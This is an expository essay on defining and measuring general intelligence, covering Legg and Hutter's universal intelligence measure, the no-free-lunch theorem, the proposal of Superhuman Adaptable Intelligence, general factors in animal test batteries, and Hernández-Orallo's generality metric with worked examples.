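They then set three criteria for a good definition. It must be feasible, so that someone could in principle build what it describes. It must be consistent, so that what it calls general intelligence is actually general. And it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

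No definition of AGI they examine meets all three. They reject Legg and Hutter's as infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. Hassabis's fails on consistency because it covers only human cognitive abilities. François Chollet's definition, based on how efficiently a system learns, is the closest to theirs, but it fails because Chollet concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. They list OpenAI's definition twice, once as inconsistent (under another paper's name) and once as impossible to assess.

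These criteria would exclude almost any definition of AGI, because a definition that covers everything is infeasible and one that covers less isn't general. But people rarely use "general" to mean "without exception". A general store doesn't sell aircraft, and a general practitioner doesn't do brain surgery. If generality comes in degrees, as Goertzel and others hold, calling a limited system general is not a contradiction.

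The paper anticipates the complaint that this is only semantics. It replies that words matter when they define a field's goal, and that calling humans general has led researchers to aim too low by trying to imitate them. This concern is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a broad machine is impossible. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, notes that LeCun expects machines to surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent. Most people would call such machines AGI.

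### Universal intelligence

The charge of infeasibility is easier to judge with Legg and Hutter's definition written out as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| π | The agent: any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward |
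| E | The set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of agent π |

One of Legg and Hutter's example environments is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. One head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. Suppose a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, which keeps the total below 1. An agent that always guesses one head then has a V of 1/2, and an agent that always guesses two heads has a V of 1/4.

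For each environment, the formula multiplies V by a weight of 2^−K, then adds up the results. Each extra bit of complexity K halves the weight, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would add up to infinity.

Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that if several hypotheses fit the evidence, the simplest is preferable. When an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers, but then gives 58. An agent that prefers simple explanations will answer 10, and the weighting ensures that this preference helps on average.

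Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits. A specialized chess program that earns the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001 on the measure. A simple learner that earns half the reward in the two easier environments and nothing in the hard one scores 0.19, nearly 200 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below an agent that just keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one.

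Nobody can compute the full sum. To know K for an environment, you would have to know what every shorter program does, to be sure that none of them describes it. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, try to make a usable version and acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward".

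Legg and Hutter say they are offering a definition, not a test. They defend the choice by comparing it to randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed all of them. They think it is better to define the ideal precisely and accept that every test of it will be imperfect. This is a good reason to keep the definition separate from any one benchmark, but it doesn't help someone decide which of two systems is more intelligent.

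The weighting also depends on the choice of computer, which the formula does not show, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter reply that switching computers changes K by at most a fixed amount, which is small for reasonable machines. But a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. On a computer built so that the single digit 0 stood for the rules of chess, chess would have a complexity of one bit and a weight of 1/2, and Deep Blue would score very well. Deciding which domains count therefore requires deciding which computers are reasonable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but objects to the weighting because it rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

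Legg and Hutter don't assume that humans would do well on their measure. They note that much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, and wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might score about as highly as a person. Their view on this point is closer to LeCun's than a reader of the argument on X would expect.

### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem as their mathematical argument against definitions with unlimited scope. As they state it, no single learning algorithm or optimisation strategy works best for every problem.

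A small example shows why the theorem holds. A cook wants to predict whether a customer will like each of three dishes. There are eight possible patterns of likes and dislikes. The customer tries two dishes and likes both, which leaves two patterns, one in which he likes the third dish and one in which he doesn't. If all eight patterns were equally likely at first, the remaining two are still equally likely, so the cook has learned nothing about the third dish. Any prediction method will be right half the time on average, including one that predicts the opposite of whatever has happened so far.

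*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the general result that if every possible assignment of labels is equally likely, every algorithm has the same expected error on cases it hasn't seen. With two labels the expected error is 1/2, and with ten it is 9/10.

The argument depends on the condition that all assignments are equally likely. Almost all the assignments in such a uniform average are noise. A bound in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) implies that at most one in 512 strings of a given length has a description even 10 bits shorter than the string itself. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that the theorem treats random worlds as just as likely as structured ones, and so makes all general learning futile, which contradicts experience. Real customers' preferences, for example, are structured, since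 those who like chicken soup often like chicken stew.

Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to simple environments, where there are patterns to find, rather than averaging uniformly, so some agents score higher than others. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to it. The version that Goldfeder and colleagues cite also covers optimisation, the search for the best of many options. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) similarly argues that some search methods have an advantage when simple problems count for more.

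The paper's other argument is that a finite system can't do well in infinitely many environments. This is true if doing well means getting a perfect score on Legg and Hutter's scale, which only AIXI, an uncomputable theoretical agent, achieves. But the scale has no pass mark and is still useful for comparing agents that score below the maximum, so "not feasible" is not a fair objection to their definition.

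Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This would follow if every task needed its own share, but an AI that can drive blue cars needs almost no extra energy to learn to drive red ones. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have structure in common, but say it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. The theorem can't show which effect is larger, because that is an empirical question. Their leading example, the protein-folding program AlphaFold, doesn't show it either, because most of the programs it beat were also specialists.

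### Is "anything important" easier to test?

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills, and the system need not already be good at everything. They expect the best results from specialised systems working together, with different systems for folding proteins and folding laundry, for example.

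This improves on many definitions of AGI because it doesn't treat human ability as an upper limit and it gives credit to both the apprentice and the home cook. Experimenters can also measure speed of learning, at least for one task at a time.

Choosing the tasks is difficult. The abstract limits SAI to "anything important" that humans can do, while the formal definition covers any task humans can do, important or not. For tasks beyond human ability, the paper requires "utility" but doesn't define it, and says the choice of definition is largely irrelevant to its argument. The choice does matter to a tester. If one system learns protein design in a day and laundry in a year, and another does the reverse, which has more SAI depends on how much each task matters.

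Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition as impossible to assess because a tester would need an ever-growing set of tasks. Their own definition has the same problem, since they describe the space of possible skills as effectively unbounded. A tester could measure learning speed on a sample of skills, but could test OpenAI's definition the same way, by measuring performance on a sample of jobs. OpenAI's definition also has an advantage, because wages give a rough public measure of economic value and nothing comparable exists for importance.

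Measuring learning speed also requires rules. A tester has to decide how well a system must perform before it counts as having learned a task, because one system might be passable within an hour and another excellent after a week. The tester also has to know what the system learned earlier, because an apprentice cook who picks up a recipe in five minutes may be a fast learner or may have worked in a restaurant that served the same dish.

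SAI is easier to test than universal intelligence, because nobody has to compute K or try infinitely many environments, but it isn't clearly easier to test than the definitions based on human work that it is meant to replace. To claim SAI, a laboratory would first have to publish a list of important tasks, and a critic could object to that list just as LeCun objects to the human one.

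## Test batteries for animals: is there a general factor?

LeCun and Hassabis were arguing about a single species, but if minds can differ in breadth, other species should show it too. Some mice should do better than other mice on many unrelated tests, and some species of monkey should do better than others. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the attempts to test this. They concluded that general intelligence probably exists in rodents and nonhuman primates as well as in humans, but that this conclusion still needed a lot of checking, especially for primates. Several of the 28 commentaries published alongside the review reject the whole approach.

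Researchers usually give many animals many tests and look for a general factor like Spearman's. Burkart and colleagues call this factor *g* when it comes from comparing individuals of one species, and *G* when it comes from comparing species.

A *g* within a species and a *G* across species can each exist without the other. Suppose that memory is unrelated to skill at using tools among chimpanzees, and also among lemurs. Neither then has a *g* for these two abilities. But if chimpanzees beat lemurs at both on average, and other primates fall in between, memory and tool use will correlate across species and produce a *G*. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009) argues that the correlations across primate species might come from shared mental mechanisms or from a spurious source, and that only detailed studies within a species can help tell which.

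### Testing an animal that can't follow instructions

A mouse has to work out what a task is and want to do it. The standard mouse battery therefore has five tasks with different rewards and threats. The mouse must learn to get through a maze, pick out the smell that marks food, find its way in a pool of water, expect something unpleasant after a signal, and act to avoid something unpleasant. A very hungry mouse may try harder to find food but has no advantage in the pool, so hunger alone is unlikely to make a mouse do well on all five.

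*Linking cognition to ecology in wild sympatric mouse lemur species* (2021) describes a larger battery of ten cognitive tests and two personality tests, given to 154 wild mouse lemurs of two species. In one test, the lemur has to reach food in a cylinder by going round to the open end instead of grabbing at it through the side. In another, it has to pull a string. In a third, called reversal learning, the lemur learns which shape or position earns a reward, and then the experimenters switch the reward to a different one. This measures how quickly an animal can abandon a rule that has stopped working. The lemurs took 1,104 tests altogether, about seven each, so many must have missed some of the twelve.

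A good battery also tests whether something other than cognitive ability explains the general factor. In one experiment that Burkart and colleagues describe, Louis Matzel's group gave 43 mice the standard battery and took 21 other measurements, including how fast each mouse ran and swam, how well it balanced and how it reacted to stress. Activity, fear, and sensory and motor ability didn't explain the general factor. Mice that explored more tended to score higher, but drugs that reduced anxiety and increased exploration didn't raise scores. Burkart and colleagues found no comparable controls in the primate studies, so a general factor in monkeys could more easily reflect boldness or appetite.

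### What the batteries found

The table gives some of the results that Burkart and colleagues collected. Each percentage is the share of the variance in all the scores that the general factor accounts for. In humans, this share is typically about 40%.

| Comparison | Subjects | Tests | General factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within a species | 241 mice | 5 | Yes, 38% |
| | 60 mice | 6, plus 3 controls | No (the largest factor had 19%) |
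| | 30 rhesus monkeys | 6 | Yes, 48% |
| | 22 cotton-top tamarins | 11 | Yes |
| | 99 chimpanzees | 13 | Yes |
| | 106 chimpanzees | 15 | No, two separate factors |
| | 16 New Zealand robins | 6 | Yes, 34% |
| | 11 bowerbirds | 6 | Yes, 44% |
| Across species | 24 groups of primates | 9 | Yes, predicting 85% of species rankings |
| | 62 primate species | 5 kinds of reported behaviour | Yes, 65% |
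| Both at once | 23 great apes of 4 species | 8 | No |
| | 99 apes and monkeys of 7 species | 17 | No |

Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) reported evidence for a general factor in pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. They chose pigeons partly because researchers often give pigeons and primates similar tasks.

The percentages for mice look much like the human one, but they aren't directly comparable. The most common method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. If there are *N* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, which is positive or zero, the share it captures is

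$$\frac{1 + (N-1)\,r}{N}$$

The general factor's share of the variance is the average of every number in the correlation table, including the 1s for each test's correlation with itself. Those 1s keep the share from falling below 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of tests, so five completely unrelated tests would still give a "general factor" of 20%. With five tests, a share of 38% requires an average correlation of only about 0.23, while with ten tests, which is closer to the size of a human battery, a share of 40% requires about 0.33.

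Small samples raise the share further, because unrelated scores can correlate by chance. With six unrelated tests and only 11 animals, the largest factor would typically account for about a third of the variance or more, so the bowerbirds' 44% is weak evidence of a general factor. The study of 241 mice provides much stronger evidence. If the true correlation between two tests were 0.2, the estimate from a sample of that size would usually fall between about 0.1 and 0.3, whereas the estimate from a sample of 22 could easily be negative or as high as 0.5.

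The study of 60 mice by Charles Locurto and colleagues is a real failure to find *g*, although its analysis included control measures for activity and stress, which have little to do with learning and so dilute a factor that depends on it. Locurto's group later found a general factor that explained 28% to 34% of the variance, but only after removing the controls. Leaving them out is defensible if the aim is to measure cognition, but it also makes a general factor easier to find.

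### One battery, two answers

The two chimpanzee studies in the table disagree even though both used tasks from the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which Herrmann and colleagues had given to apes and toddlers. In 2010 Herrmann and colleagues reanalyzed their data to see whether individuals who did well on one task also did well on others. They sorted the tasks into domains in advance and found two factors in chimpanzees and three in children, with no general factor in either. William Hopkins and colleagues tested a different group of 99 chimpanzees, used the scores to group the tasks, and found a general factor.

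Part of the disagreement comes from rotation, a step in which a researcher can mathematically turn the factors so that each lines up with its own cluster of tests. This makes the clusters easier to see, but it also divides among them the variance that a general factor would have had. Before rotation, Hopkins's data showed a general factor larger than random data would produce, but after rotation they seemed to show none. The scores weren't just noise, since they were stable when 86 of the chimpanzees took the tests again two years later.

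The best reason to distrust the negative result for chimpanzees is that the same analysis found no *g* in 105 children. Psychologists have found *g* in human test scores for over a century, so an analysis that misses it in children might also miss it in chimpanzees. However, the children were only two and a half, and the battery included social tasks, which human intelligence tests usually leave out, so *g* may really be weaker at that age or in that mix of tasks.

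### Comparing species

The evidence for *G* looks stronger. Robert Deaner and colleagues combined laboratory results on nine kinds of task, such as reaching food by an indirect route, tracking a hidden object and reversal learning. Great apes did better than every other group, and species with larger brains tended to rank higher. Simon Reader and colleagues used published reports of behaviour rather than laboratory tests. They counted reports of each species inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving one another. Species with many reports of one of these behaviours tended to have many reports of the others.

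Counts of reports can misrepresent what a species is able to do. In their commentary, David Shuker and colleagues point out that an observer watching forty monkeys will see more of every behaviour than one watching five. Reader and colleagues corrected for the amount of research on each species, but not for the number of animals observed. Ludwig Huber adds that reports of true imitation in marmosets and tamarins are very rare, although careful laboratory tests have shown that marmosets can imitate.

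Burkart and colleagues reply that if these counts were only noise, they wouldn't correlate with brain size. But group size would bias the counts systematically, and because larger-brained primates tend to have more complex social lives, that bias could also produce the correlation. A better reply is that Reader's *G* also correlates with Deaner's, which comes from tests of captive animals. It would be surprising if two such different methods ranked species similarly because of unrelated flaws. Across 11 species, Deaner's *G* also correlates with scores on separate tests of self-control, with an R² of 0.66.

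When researchers give the same tests to individuals of several species and analyse all the scores together, the general factor disappears. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores are too noisy and that great apes are too alike for a difference in *G* to show. Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues propose another reason: a task can be too easy for one species or too hard for another. If every child passes a task, children's scores on it can't correlate with anything. When Woodley of Menie and colleagues compared children with chimpanzees, the gap was widest on the tasks most closely tied to *g*, especially after they removed tasks on which the children's scores hardly varied. The relationship became nearly perfect when only three tasks were left. Three points often fall close to a line by chance, so this result doesn't settle the question, although Burkart and colleagues treat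 it as solved.

### Macphail's hypothesis

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that vertebrates other than humans may not differ in intelligence at all. On this view, a fish, a pigeon and a monkey can all learn the same kinds of things, and their scores differ because of differences in perception, motivation and motor skill, which he called contextual variables. According to *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), he also questioned whether intelligent behaviour in animals involves anything beyond associative learning, or learning that one event or action goes with another.

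This hypothesis is hard to refute, even though it sounds absurd when applied to a chimpanzee and a frog. Suppose pigeons take longer than monkeys to learn which coloured lid hides food. They may be slower learners, or they may see the colours differently, want the food less or find the lid awkward to lift. An experimenter can change the colours, the food and the lid, but a defender of the hypothesis can always suggest another explanation. Locurto says in his commentary that a proper test of reversal learning would have to compare species repeatedly using sight, smell, touch and other senses, and he doesn't expect anyone to do it.

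Contextual variables can affect test results. Female marmosets and tamarins have outperformed males at solving problems, but the males spend more time watching for danger and care less about food. When researchers accounted for attention, the males did just as well. Memory tests can also mislead. If food is under one of two cups, a monkey that chooses at random gets it half the time and has little reason to remember where it is. With more cups, guessing works less often, and the monkey is more likely to show how much it can remember.

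Burkart and colleagues think reversal learning largely avoids the problem. Each animal first has to learn the original rule to a fixed standard, so an animal with poor eyesight gets extra practice before the rule is reversed. In marmosets, the time taken to learn the first rule didn't predict how well they coped with the reversal. Reversal learning was also the task most closely linked to Deaner's *G*. Shuker and colleagues are less convinced, because primates differ in eyesight and dexterity in ways that could affect many tasks at once. Extra practice also can't equalise motivation, so an animal that cares less about the reward may give up sooner when the old rule stops working.

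*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* argues that research on birds now counts against Macphail on both points. Irene Pepperberg's commentary on Burkart and colleagues describes, for example, a grey parrot that learned to say "none" when two objects had nothing in common, or no differences. Without further training, it used the word when two objects were the same size, and later when no set in a collection had the number of objects it was asked about. This is hard to explain as a simple habit, but it is weaker evidence that species differ, because a defender of Macphail could say that another bird might do the same if it could talk.

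Believers in animal *g* can similarly explain away negative results. Burkart and colleagues acknowledge that a study may find no general factor because there isn't one or because it tested too few animals. Ruben Arslan and colleagues complain that the review contains no species in which researchers tested enough animals with suitable methods and still found no general factor. Until there is one, it's difficult to say what a species without *g* would look like.

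### Abilities fitted to a way of life

The opposite view to Macphail's is that species differ a great deal, but in too many ways to rank. On this view, each mind is a bundle of abilities that evolved for particular problems. A bird that stores food may have an excellent memory for places without being especially good at anything else. Some behaviour that looks intelligent is rigid. If something interrupts a digging wasp while it is measuring a hole for its larva and prey, the wasp has to start the whole sequence again.

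Some mammals also seem to have uneven abilities. Spotted hyenas' social skills match those of the larger monkeys and apes, but there's no evidence that they're unusually good at anything else. Marmosets and tamarins do better than capuchins and squirrel monkeys on social tasks but worse on physical ones. Huber notes that New Caledonian crows, which use tools in the wild, haven't proved cleverer in experiments than related crows that don't.

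Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch argue against ranking species, writing that "a smart elephant makes a lousy bat". The psychologist Robert Sternberg objects that the batteries measure what humans think animal intelligence should be, and would prefer to test how well animals find food, make shelter and avoid predators. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, summarises a similar argument, that comparative psychologists overvalue human-like abilities and wrongly assume that skills cluster in animals as they do in people.

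Burkart and colleagues have a fair answer to Sternberg. Experimenters who test a food-storing bird only on stored food can't tell whether its memory is specialised or generally good, so they need to give it an unfamiliar problem. But the choice of problem still matters, because a battery of cups and sticks will suit animals with hands.

The primate results count against the extreme view that minds consist only of separate specialisms, since on that view each species should have its own mixture of strengths and there should be no stable *G*. The results are compatible with some specialisms, and Burkart and colleagues think that most animal minds combine specialised abilities with general ones. They also point out that the two are easy to confuse, because a skill practised for years can become as quick and automatic as an instinct. For example, chimpanzees from communities that use tools see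 a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities don't.

### Other things that could produce a general factor

Even a real and repeatable *g* might not come from a general ability. Arden and Zietsch suggest that harmful mutations could cause it. Many genes affect more than one part of the brain, and a random change to a complicated system usually makes it worse, so an animal with more harmful mutations may be slightly worse at everything, even if its abilities are otherwise separate. Franck Ramus reaches a similar conclusion by extending Thomson's old argument about *g*. He argues that separate abilities share genes, brain chemistry and nutrition, so they should vary together to some extent in any animal with a nervous system, and even a completely specialised mind could have a *g*.

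A similar argument applies to *G*. Leaf-eating primates generally live in smaller groups, cover less ground and use fewer tools than primates with a varied diet. Shuker and colleagues point out that separate adaptations to group size, ranging and tool use would still be correlated across species.

The tests may also have something narrower in common, which is that they reward animals that form associations quickly. Most animals have to learn each task by trial and error, so a quick learner will do well on a colour task, a maze and a smell task. Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea propose calling this factor *a*, for associative learning, until someone shows that it's more than that. They recommend training every animal to the same standard and then giving it a single trial with new materials, so it has to apply what it knows without time to learn again. *Intra-individual variation in performance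 on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018) also notes that the same statistical factor might depend on association in animals and on rules in humans.

Some evidence points to a richer ability in mice. Mice with a higher *g* were better at searching a complicated maze efficiently and at working out what a new item meant by ruling out familiar ones. Training mice's working memory, which holds information in use, also raised their *g*. Locurto considers these results valuable but objects that they only come from more laboratory tests. Human *g* predicts school results, jobs and health, and he thinks animal *g* also needs to predict something outside the laboratory.

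So far, results are mixed on whether general scores predict survival and breeding success. One study of 21 bowerbirds found that males with a higher general score had more success in mating, while the study of 11 found no connection. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (2023) reports a link with survival. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022) found that higher general performance went with less success in raising chicks until they left the nest. A negative result doesn't disprove general intelligence, because a clever animal may spend less time watching for predators or looking after its young. For the same reason, survival and breeding are poor substitutes for the exam results and careers that psychologists use to check human tests.

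### What a general factor says about breadth

A general factor (*g*) describes how the members of a group differ, so it is little evidence of how many things any of them can do. If a restaurant's cooks can make only toast, porridge and boiled eggs, but the best cook is best at all three and the worst is worst at all three, the restaurant has a strong *g*. In another restaurant, every cook can make sixty dishes, but one is best at soups, another at bread and another at fish. This second group may have no *g*, although each of its cooks is far more general than anyone in the first.

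Suppose two cooks have the same general talent for learning, but one has spent ten years on pastry and the other ten years on fish. Their scores would reflect their training, and among cooks with such different training, the correlations between tests could vanish. Burkart and colleagues warn that this can happen with animals from different backgrounds, which is one reason they recommend testing animals that grew up in similar conditions.

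Tasks that every mouse passes, or that every mouse fails, add nothing to *g*, like a school subject in which all the pupils get the same mark. But these tasks still matter for judging how general a mouse is, because that requires a list of what mice can and can't do.

*G* comes closer to the question because it concerns whole species and suggests that their abilities tend to increase together. If so, a species' skill at reversal learning might help predict whether it can use tools. But the best evidence for *G* comes from primates, and it describes a tendency among animals that share much of their biology. An engineer could build a system with one of those abilities and none of the others.

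A high individual score doesn't show that an agent is general either. In *I.G*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) compares two agents that take the same five tests. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on each, and the other gets a perfect score on four and zero on the fifth. Both average 0.8, and if the tests count equally towards *g*, they get the same *g* score, although the first looks more general. To see the difference, a tester has to look at each agent's results separately and know how hard the fifth test was.

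## A measure of one agent's generality, separate from its capability

The agent that got zero on the fifth test may have reached its limit if that test was much harder than the other four, but the zero is a strange gap if the test was the easiest. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) base a measure of generality on this difference. It uses one agent's results and a difficulty for each task, and in its basic form it requires no comparison with other agents. They call an agent fully general if it solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. A cook who can make every dish up to the difficulty of an omelette, and nothing harder, is fully general but not very capable.

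The definition doesn't require counting kinds of task, a step that causes trouble for most other definitions. A gap in an agent's abilities lowers its score whatever domain the gap is in, as long as the test includes tasks of that kind. If the test includes only egg dishes, a cook who can only cook eggs may be rated fully general.

Measuring generality by how little an agent's scores vary from task to task would be simpler but can mislead, as an example from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues shows. Two agents attempt six tasks with four questions each, and both get 15 of the 24 questions right. The first gets two or three right on every task, while the second gets nearly everything right on four tasks and nothing right on the other two. The first no longer seems more general once the difficulty of each question is known. It fails some questions at every level of difficulty, including all the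 questions from one subject area, which the test had scattered across several tasks, whereas the second does well on easy questions and fails as they get harder.

### From a curve to a number

The measure starts with an agent characteristic curve, which plots how often an agent succeeds at each level of difficulty. Difficulty, *h*, is on the horizontal axis, and the integrals below are over *h* from zero upwards.

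| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | ψ(h) | The share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the agent solves |
| Capability | Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh | The area under the curve |
| Moment | M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh | The same area, with each success weighted by its difficulty |
| Spread | S = √(2M − Ψ²) | How far the successes are from being packed at the easy end |
| Generality | Γ = 1/S | High when the spread is low |

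Unlike an average score, capability doesn't depend on how many questions a test has at each difficulty. Adding a hundred hard questions would lower most agents' averages but leave their curves, and so their capability, roughly unchanged.

The formula for spread looks arbitrary at first. A fully general agent solves everything from 0 up to Ψ, which makes its moment Ψ²/2, the smallest possible for that capability. So 2M − Ψ² is zero for a fully general agent, and it grows as successes move from easier tasks to harder ones. Some algebra gives a more intuitive version:

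$$S^2 = 2\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\left[\int_0^h \bigl(1-\psi(x)\bigr)\,dx\right]dh$$

The term in square brackets is the amount of easier material that the agent fails. Squared spread therefore measures how often the agent solves a harder task while failing an easier one. For example, burning toast increases the spread of a cook who can make a perfect soufflé, while ruining only the soufflé would not.

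### Three agents with the same capability

Suppose that difficulties run evenly from 0 to 10, and that three agents all have a capability of 5.

| Agent | Tasks it solves | Ψ | M | S | Γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Everything below 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C | Only tasks above 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

For agent A, 2M and Ψ² are both 25, so the spread is zero. For agent B, 2M is 50. Subtracting Ψ² leaves 25, so the spread is the square root of 25, which is 5. For agent C, 2M is 75. Subtracting Ψ² leaves 50, so the spread is about 7.07. No agent with a capability of 5 on this test could be less general than C.

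Agent A is also the easiest to predict. If it solves one task, it will solve every easier task, so a few tests near its limit show almost exactly which tasks it can solve. If two agents are both fully general, the more capable one can do everything the other can, which is rarely true of agents like C.

Agent B's curve is harder to interpret because two very different cooks could produce it. One makes every soup, however elaborate, but can't bake any bread, while the other has a 50% chance of ruining any dish. The first is specialised and the second is unreliable, but both have a generality of 0.2. Hernández-Orallo's 2018 notes deal with this by counting a task as solved only if the agent's expected success rate on it passes a threshold, such as 70%. The unreliable cook would then solve nothing. But applying the threshold requires a good estimate of the agent's success rate on each task, which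 a tester can't get from one attempt.

The number 0.2 also means little by itself. If the same difficulties ran from 0 to 100, agent B's spread would be 50 and its generality 0.02. To compare results between tests, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use a normalised version of the generality measure, which gives agent A a score of 1, agent B a score of 0 and agent C a score of −1.

Reversing the difficulty ranking turns a task rated 2 into an 8. Agent A still solves the same tasks, but they are now the hard ones, so its spread rises from 0 to 7.07 and its generality falls from infinite to 0.14. Agent C becomes fully general, and agent B's generality does not change. A tester could make any agent that reliably solves some tasks and fails others look fully general by ranking the tasks it solves as the easiest. The measure is therefore only as good as the difficulty function, the rule that assigns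 each task its difficulty.

### People, rats and iris classifiers

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to a wide range of existing and new test results. The last column shows whether more capable subjects tended to be more general (a positive correlation) or less general (a negative one).

| Test | Subjects | Source of difficulty | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
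| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Resources needed for a solution | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Memory for scents | 10 rats | Number of scents | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying irises | 419 programs | Similar flowers of other species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
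| Classifying irises | The same programs | Depth in a decision tree | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Chess tournament | 12 programs | Opponent's final score | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Atari games | 23 AI systems, one human reference | Share of systems below the human | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Atari games | The same subjects | Score thresholds | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Other video games | 23 AI systems | Score thresholds | 0.78 | 0.02 |
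| Physical tasks | 53 orangutans | Score thresholds | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate Cognition Test Battery | Children, chimpanzees, orangutans | Score thresholds | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The table leaves out a second chess tournament, held in Leiden, whose published figures are probably a copying error. The figures, 0.41 and 0.32, are identical to those for the letter series. A caption in the paper also describes the Leiden programs as more general than those in the first tournament, although 0.41 is much lower than 0.73.

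In nine of the twelve rows, the correlation between generality and capability is between −0.2 and 0.2, so a tester could infer very little about a subject's generality from its capability. The main exception is object recognition, at 0.92, but that row compares only eight groups, and the paper warns that the experiment's design alone may have caused the correlation. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take the results as evidence against Spearman's law of diminishing returns, the hypothesis that *g* is weaker among more able people. They limit this claim to the law as restated in their own terms. The original law is about correlations within groups, so it could still be true.

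The letter series give the clearest case of high capability with low generality. People and programs had to continue a series of letters or fill in a missing letter. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions did very well overall and could solve some difficult series, but they were less general than most of the people because they failed easy series that followed a different kind of pattern.

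The maze test asked people to find the route that collected the most dots. About 13% had a negative score, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes. Some may have used a strategy that only suits certain mazes, such as staying near the middle. The average of 0.31 is less impressive than it looks, because the formula for normalised generality includes a square root, which magnifies small differences. Someone who scores 0.31 has a spread only about 5% smaller than someone whose success is unrelated to difficulty.

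The rats had to tell a new scent from one they had smelled before, with up to 72 scents in a session. Their accuracy stayed nearly flat as the number of scents grew, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take as a reason to doubt that rats have a fixed memory capacity. If they did, they should do well up to some number of scents and then fail. Guessing may also explain the flat curves, because a rat that chooses between two scents at random is right half the time, however many scents it has to remember, so its accuracy can't fall to zero.

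The highest scores partly reflect the method. The last four rows of the table come from tests with no ready-made difficulty levels, so the researchers derived them from the scores. They set a series of score thresholds for each task and treated each threshold as a separate item, with higher thresholds counting as harder. An agent that passes a high threshold must also pass all the lower ones, so its curve can never rise and its normalised generality can never be negative. The primate battery's 0.91 is therefore not comparable with the 0.31 from the mazes.

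The paper suggests that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of 2021, but the evidence is thin. Some programs in the letter test were trivial, including several that always gave the same letter. In a separate comparison, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. However, that comparison pooled many people into one curve, which can make each person look less general than they are. If half of a group solves every task up to difficulty 4 and the other half every task up to difficulty 6, each person is fully general, but the group's curve has a spread of 1.

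### Two ways to decide what is hard

The results can depend heavily on the difficulty function, as they did when programs identified the species of 150 irises from the size of their petals and sepals. One difficulty function counts how many of the ten most similar flowers belong to another species. The other counts how many tests a decision tree needs to classify the flower. The programs and their answers were the same in both analyses, but the correlation between generality and capability changed from −0.32 to 0.11. The most capable program changed from a neural network to a linear discriminant, a much simpler method, and a different program became the most general.

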